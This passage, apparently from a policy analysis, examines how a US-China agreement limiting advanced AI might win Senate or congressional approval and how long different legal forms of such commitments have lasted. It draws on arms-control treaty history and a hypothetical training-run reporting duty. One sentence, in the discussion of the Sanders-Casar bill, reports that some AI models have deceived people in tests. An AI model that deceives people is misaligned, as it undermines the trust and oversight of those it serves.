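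| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Reagan | 93–5 (1988) | 98% | 91% |
| START I | George H. W. Bush | 93–6 (1992) | 98% | 88% |
| START II | George H. W. Bush | 87–4 (1996) | 100% | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton | 48–51 (1999) | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty | George W. Bush | 95–0 (2003) | 100% | 100% |
| New START | Obama | 71–26 (2010) | 100% | 33% |

Most of the party figures come from Kreps and colleagues. (Their own table misdates a few votes and gives Democratic support for New START as 90 percent, but all 26 votes against it came from Republicans.)

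Republican senators overwhelmingly supported the treaties that Republican presidents had signed and mostly opposed the two that Democrats had signed. The most useful comparison is between START II, which a Republican had signed, and the test ban, which Bill Clinton had signed, because the Senate voted on both while Clinton was president and Republicans controlled the chamber.

This is consistent with the argument about reputation but doesn't prove it. The test ban would have permanently prohibited nuclear tests, which many Republicans thought the United States might need, while START II reduced the number of deployed weapons. The parties had also grown further apart by 2010. Since all six treaties had the same label, the votes can't show how a different label would have affected support. The Chemical Weapons Convention divided Senate Republicans almost in half even though industry strongly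 supported it.

Trade divides the parties differently. When the Senate approved NAFTA in 1993, 34 of the 44 Republicans who voted supported it, compared with 27 of 55 Democrats. In 2015, only 28 House Democrats voted for trade promotion authority. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement won large majorities of both parties, but only after Democrats negotiated changes to it.

Calling an AI agreement "trade" would not necessarily attract Republicans. Senators who voted for NAFTA were voting for lower tariffs and access to the Mexican market. If a senator from Iowa supported it because it would help farmers sell corn, her vote is not evidence that she would support a cap on AI training with "trade" in its title.

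### How advocates adapt the message

Conservative supporters of a deal with China tend to make Trump the central figure. Salvador (2026) wrote *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, after the Beijing summit in May. He presented AI guardrails as a way to keep dangerous models from terrorists, promised technical verification so that the United States would not have to trust China, and suggested that a deal could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize. He also cited the 77 percent figure as evidence of support "among Americans", although the poll covered only Republican voters.

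In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jason Hausenloy wants the United States to compete hard in commercial AI but make sure that nobody builds superintelligence. He would offer China a deal while threatening cyberattacks on data centres that broke it. In the Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, similarly invokes Trump's book on dealmaking in asking him for a strong international agreement.

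Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, unveiled a bill on September 23, 2026, the day before Xi's state visit. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it.

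Sanders argued that it was irresponsible to let companies continue if their own leaders admitted they were losing control. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. If read broadly, this ban could cover models already on sale, since some have deceived people in tests.

The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department toward international agreements banning superintelligence, but the American ban would take effect without one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The conservative men in the focus groups had much the same worry.

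Hausenloy and Sanders both want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but their messages have little in common and their policies differ. Hausenloy relies on a bargain between two presidents, backed by threats, while Sanders and Casar would start with a new federal agency and strict rules for American companies. Steinhauser praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse their ban, a disagreement that better wording would not remove.

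Trump's message makes a shared limit on AI harder to justify. In the week of Xi's visit, he told the United Nations that whoever won superintelligence would win overall, and again rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI. If he later signed a limit, he would have to explain why it was neither a concession in the race nor a globalist scheme. An agreement with China alone, that he had negotiated himself and that American inspectors could check, would be easier to defend than one run by an international agency.

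Democrats might support that agreement too. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, called in September for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". He and Trump's conservative supporters could vote for the same text while describing it very differently. This is fairly normal in Congress and probably more realistic than finding one framing that everyone likes.

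### What the 2026 midterms change

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. During the campaign, 71 percent of voters said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). But it is unclear whether the result reflected voters' views on AI, since two months before the election they trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on the subject, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026).

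Democrats will chair the committees and control most of the floor schedule. They could hold a hearing on a bill like the one from Sanders and Casar, or use a spending or defence bill to require companies to report AI incidents, but Trump could veto any bill he opposed. They could also refuse to schedule a vote on an agreement that Trump wanted.

Treaties will still need a two-thirds Senate vote, and Democrats will have fewer than the 67 seats they would need to approve one alone. A united caucus of 53, for example, would need 14 Republicans, one more than the 13 who voted for New START.

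An agreement that Congress approved by joint resolution would need a simple majority in each house, though the Senate would usually need 60 votes to end debate first. The same 53 Democrats would then need seven Republicans instead of 14. The agreement's legal form could therefore matter more for the vote than whether it is called security, trade or science.

For the next two years, a Republican president will face a Democratic Senate, as Nixon did in 1972 and Reagan did in 1988. The Senate approved arms agreements from both by huge margins. Trump could have the same advantage, since most Democrats already favour cooperation with China and many Republicans would be reluctant to vote against him.

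However, the parties are much more hostile to each other now. In Kreps and colleagues' model, a senator benefits from denying the other party's president a victory, and a large enough benefit can outweigh the merits of a treaty. *Trump and AI* reports that 86 percent of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in September. Senate Democrats might demand something in return for their votes, such as a law requiring domestic safety tests.

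If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, the concessions needed to win Senate support would probably be different. The new president would need a hawkish Republican senator to endorse the agreement, and that senator might ask for stricter chip export controls or more money for military AI. Stricter controls could make China less willing to sign, so the president might be tempted to bypass the Senate and make a weaker agreement alone.

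## How long each kind of commitment has lasted

A president who bypasses the Senate can make an agreement more easily, but the next president may be able to abandon it just as easily. A durable commitment can mean one that a president can't withdraw from alone, one backed by domestic law that keeps binding companies after the United States has left, or one of a kind that has usually lasted a long time. A commitment can be durable in one sense but not another. The ABM Treaty, for example, lasted 30 years, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it without asking Congress.

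### Whether a president can leave alone

The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but not how it leaves them, and presidents have claimed that power. In 1978 Jimmy Carter gave notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, and the lawsuit against him, *Goldwater v. Carter*, failed. George W. Bush gave six months' notice on the ABM Treaty in December 2001 because he wanted to build missile defences that the treaty banned. Thirty-two House members sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case.

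Donald Trump withdrew the United States from two more arms control treaties in his first term. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty prohibited. In November 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. Congress had tried to slow that exit by requiring the administration to warn it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The administration gave notice without waiting, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional.

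Republican presidents signed all three of these treaties, and later Republican presidents ended them. An AI agreement could likewise be ended by the next president, even one from the same party as the president who signed it.

Congress has gone further to protect NATO. A 2023 law, which Marco Rubio sponsored as a senator, forbids the president to leave the alliance without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. Executive Functions' *The Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs Powers* (2026) calls this a rare case of Congress constraining a president's foreign policy. It defends the limit as lawful but says that probably no one could sue to enforce it. Trump has weakened the alliance without leaving it, for example by withdrawing troops from Germany. A president could similarly weaken an AI agreement without leaving it by telling officials to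 send the required reports late or not at all.

| Commitment | Form | When the United States took part | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Treaty | 1972–2002 | Bush withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Treaty | 1988–2019 | Trump withdrew |
| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty | 2002–2020 | Trump withdrew |
| New START | Treaty | 2011–2026 | It expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | Non-binding instrument | 2015–2018 | Trump withdrew |
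| Paris Agreement | Executive agreement | 2016–2020 and 2021–2026 | Trump withdrew twice |

### The expiry of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. It expired on February 5, 2026, without either president having to withdraw.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for another year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the offer did not include verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that Washington never formally answered. The treaty's expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to PBS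 News' *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026).

Russia then said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Trump wanted a better treaty, which his officials said should take account of all Russia's nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START left out, and deal with China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks at this stage, arguing that the United States and Russia should make cuts first.

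Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on November 19, the same day that Trump and Xi discussed AI. The three leaders declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but by December there were still no negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The association was unimpressed, because the same countries had made a stronger statement in 2022 and had been holding formal nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010.

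Governments sometimes observe limits that do not legally bind them. When the 1972 Interim Agreement's five-year term ended, both sides said they would keep to it, and the United States broadly observed SALT II, which the Senate never approved, until 1986. But those governments had either a successor under negotiation or a finished text to follow, and in 2026 there was neither. The Federation of American Scientists says that budget cuts at the State Department and other agencies have also reduced the government's capacity to carry out a new agreement. If a later president wanted to revive the limits, many of the people who knew how to run them might be gone.

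### The Iran deal and the Paris Agreement

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took 20 months of intensive negotiation and lasted about two and a half years. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. President Barack Obama made the deal as a non-binding political commitment, so President Donald Trump did not have to give notice before withdrawing the United States in May 2018.

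American law also made the Iran deal easy to leave. Congress had not repealed the main sanctions. Obama had suspended them with waivers that the president had to keep renewing, so Trump could bring many of them back by not renewing the waivers. An AI deal would have the same weakness if it relied on a president repeatedly waiving export controls.

The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 gave Congress a chance to stop the Iran deal before it took effect. The Act requires the president to submit any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme to Congress, including non-binding ones, and to leave statutory sanctions in place during the review. In September 2015, opponents won 58 Senate votes to advance a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 they needed. The deal therefore went ahead without majority support in the Senate, which made it an obvious target for the next president.

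The act applies according to an agreement's subject, so officials can't avoid it by changing the title or legal form. They can still argue that an agreement isn't about Iran's nuclear programme. This question arose in June 2026, when the United States and Iran signed a page-and-a-half memorandum to end the war that Trump had started in February. Senators of both parties said Congress had to review it (Roll Call, *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*, 2026), and Trump said he was willing to send it to them (The Straits Times, *US lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal*, 2026). The White House gave Congress a copy within days (Mahmoud, *La Casa Blanca remite al Congreso el Memorando firmado entre Washington y Teherán*, 2026). This did not necessarily mean it accepted that the act applied.

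The review normally lasts 30 days, but agreements submitted in the summer of 2015 were subject to a 60-day period. *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (Bridgeman, 2026) argued that Congress should repeal the act because otherwise the government would have to prolong the war or ignore the law. Executive Functions expected a review to delay sanctions relief at most, since Congress would not find the supermajorities needed to block the deal. The act does not stop a later president from abandoning an agreement that has passed review. A similar law for AI would give Congress more control over which agreements took effect, but it wouldn't make them last longer unless it also restricted withdrawal.

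Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016, also without a vote in Congress. Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave, but members could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and withdrawal took another year after notice. The United States therefore remained a member until November 2020. President Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. The delay of more than three years after Trump's first announcement was due to the agreement's exit rules, since no American law required the United States to stay.

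Executive Functions argues that when one president makes an important foreign policy alone, it tends to be reversed repeatedly as the presidency changes hands. This fits the Iran and Paris cases well, but presidents can abandon treaties too. Trump has withdrawn from the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved in 1992. A treaty may also be harder to rejoin. Some legal scholars think a president could rejoin the convention based on the Senate's original consent, while others think this would require a new two-thirds vote. The dispute also affects the Paris Agreement, since only members of the convention can belong to it.

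### Nyarko's comparison of treaties and executive agreements

A few famous cases may not represent the thousands of agreements that attract little attention. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), compared 7,966 treaties and executive agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko recorded when each agreement disappeared from the State Department's regularly published list of agreements in force, and identified the treaties by the document numbers they received when presidents submitted them to the Senate.

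Many of the agreements were still in force when the data ended, so nobody could know how long they would eventually last. Leaving them out would have removed many of the most durable ones. Nyarko instead used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. It treats such an agreement as having lasted at least until that date. The main model has this form:

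risk of ending = baseline risk at that age × e<sup>(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)</sup>

Each *x* is a feature of the agreement, such as whether it is a treaty, and each *b* measures how much that feature raises or lowers the risk. As an invented example, suppose executive agreements had a 4 percent chance of ending each year and treaties had a 2 percent chance. After 20 years, about 44 percent of the executive agreements and 67 percent of the treaties would still be in force.

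Nyarko found that treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after controlling for the subject, the partner country, the president who made the agreement and the degree of divided government. Nyarko concludes that a president can use a treaty to show other governments that a promise is serious, because winning the Senate's consent takes political effort.

However, the result depends on which executive agreements one compares with treaties. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*, notes that agreements Congress approves after signature, such as free trade agreements, may last about as long as treaties. Those that end sooner tend to rest on authority Congress granted in advance. An AI agreement that both houses approve after signature might therefore last about as long as a treaty.

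It is also hard to tell whether the treaty form makes agreements last, because presidents may use treaties for commitments they already expect to last. Swaine's *Samsons or Methuselahs?* gives two ways this could happen. A president may choose a treaty when support for the agreement is already high, and senators may insist on one when the stakes are large. Either habit would make treaties outlast executive agreements even if the form had no effect. Nyarko's controls reduce this problem but can't remove it, because two defence agreements with the same country can differ greatly in importance.

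Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, makes the more basic objection that the study ignores how long governments meant each agreement to last. The study counts an agreement that ends on schedule the same as one that a president ends early. START I, for example, expired as planned in December 2009 and dropped off the list, and New START replaced it 14 months later.

Governments often choose short terms because they expect conditions to change. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term let them all sign, and they renegotiated the quotas several times over the next two decades. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent, but the cooperation continued. In a random sample that included 76 agreements with American participation,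 Koremenos found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with this kind of uncertainty and to have a fixed term.

Long life can be a sign that an agreement requires very little of its members. Koremenos argues that the coffee agreements, under which the United States had to help run a cartel, required more of the United States than some permanent human rights treaties have. Swaine points out that an agreement can stay on the State Department's list for years after everyone has stopped following it.

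Nyarko cites three cases in which foreign governments supposedly demanded a treaty as proof of American commitment. Swaine found that in two of them, SALT II and the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the demand came from American senators. Russia wanted the Moscow Treaty's promises to be binding, but that is different from wanting a Senate vote. If China similarly cared only that an AI agreement was binding, an executive agreement might satisfy it.

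The study is good evidence that treaties have lasted longer than executive agreements, but much weaker evidence that turning an executive agreement into a treaty would make it last longer. A better test would record each agreement's planned end date and count only exits before that date. The data cover only binding agreements, so they don't show how long something like the Shenzhen understanding on military AI is likely to last.

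### Laws that outlast the agreement

A president may be able to take the United States out of an agreement, but only Congress can repeal a law. If a president withdrew the country from the Chemical Weapons Convention, possessing a chemical weapon would still be a federal crime, because Congress made it one in 1998. But international inspectors would stop coming to American plants, and the parts of the law that govern their visits would have no practical effect.

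Congress can also write a law that ends when the agreement does. Most of the law that carried out the free trade agreement with South Korea, for example, ceases to have effect if the agreement terminates. This makes sense for tariffs, since the United States would not want to keep favouring Korean goods after South Korea had stopped favouring American ones. It makes less sense for a safety rule, because a law requiring American companies to report dangerous AI systems would be useful to the American government even if China stopped exchanging reports.

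If Congress had the power to pass a law only because it carried out a treaty, as *Missouri v. Holland* allows, leaving the treaty could also weaken the law's constitutional basis. Congress could guard against this by including findings about interstate commerce in an AI law from the start.

### Leaving a trade agreement that Congress approved

No court has settled whether a president can leave a free trade agreement without going back to Congress, and the Congressional Research Service treats the question as open. The Trade Act of 1974 requires trade agreements made under its procedures to allow withdrawal after an initial period of up to three years, with no more than six months' notice. It doesn't specify whether the president may give that notice alone.

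Supporters of presidential power can point out that presidents already end treaties without the Senate, and that Congress knew about the exit clause when it approved the agreement and could have kept the decision for itself. Opponents can answer that a president alone can't end an agreement that Congress approved by law under its own power over foreign commerce. This argument is stronger for a trade agreement than for an arms control treaty, because the president has much less independent power over trade than over defence.

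The two sides might also disagree about what a withdrawal would change. A president's notice could end the promise to another country but leave tariff rates in American law unchanged. But if the law expires with the agreement, as most of the law implementing the South Korean agreement does, the president's notice could in effect repeal an act of Congress. Unilateral withdrawal would then be more powerful but also easier to challenge in court, since an importer whose tariffs rose would have good grounds to sue.

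Trump threatened to leave NAFTA in his first term but replaced it with the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement. In 2026, he put that agreement's future in doubt by refusing to renew it, without having to withdraw.

### A duty to report large training runs

A US order requiring companies to tell the government about large AI training runs lasted less than 15 months. Biden issued it in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies for national defence, and it covered runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

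Suppose that in 2027 the United States and China promised to notify each other of every run above the same threshold, and that a U.S. president who opposed the promise took office in January 2029. The legal form of the promise would determine what the new president could undo.

| Legal vehicle | What the new president could end | What would remain | How a later president could restore the exchange with China |
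|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty, with a separate reporting law | The promise to China, after the notice period | Companies' duty to report to the US government | Possibly only with a new two-thirds vote |
| Congressional-executive agreement, with a reporting duty in the approving law | Probably the promise to China, though Congress might contest this | Companies' duty, unless the law ties it to the agreement | By a new agreement, if the law still authorises one |
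| Sole executive agreement | The promise, and any order to companies under older laws | No new duty in law | By a new agreement |
| Non-binding instrument | The promise, immediately, and any order to companies under older laws | No new duty in law | By a new joint statement |

The biggest difference is between the first two rows and the last two, and it comes from the reporting law. Without such a law, a treaty would impose no more duties on American companies than a joint statement would. Congress could also pass the law without any agreement with China, and the law would be just as durable.

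A hostile president could still refuse to enforce the law, for example by telling the Commerce Department not to pursue companies that failed to report. Companies that relied on this would be taking a risk, because the federal government usually has five years to seek a civil fine. A company that hid a training run in the summer of 2029 could face a penalty from a new administration in 2033. Companies would not face this risk if the reporting requirement came from an executive order and the president revoked it before the training run.

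The law could also survive and become useless. If the computation needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, then after four years a run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations could produce a model as capable as one that originally needed 10<sup>26</sup>, and the law would not cover it. Koremenos recommends short agreements that governments can renegotiate for this kind of uncertainty. The domestic law doesn't have to be equally short. Congress could make the duty permanent and let the Commerce Department lower the threshold but not raise it. A hostile president could then block further reductions but could not formally weaken the rule.

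China would probably stop sending its own reports once the American ones stopped, whatever legal form the agreement took. But if a law had kept American companies reporting to their own government, a president who took office in 2033 could offer to resume the exchange within weeks. Without that law, the president would first have to persuade Congress to pass one, or repeat Biden's order and hope that it lasted longer.
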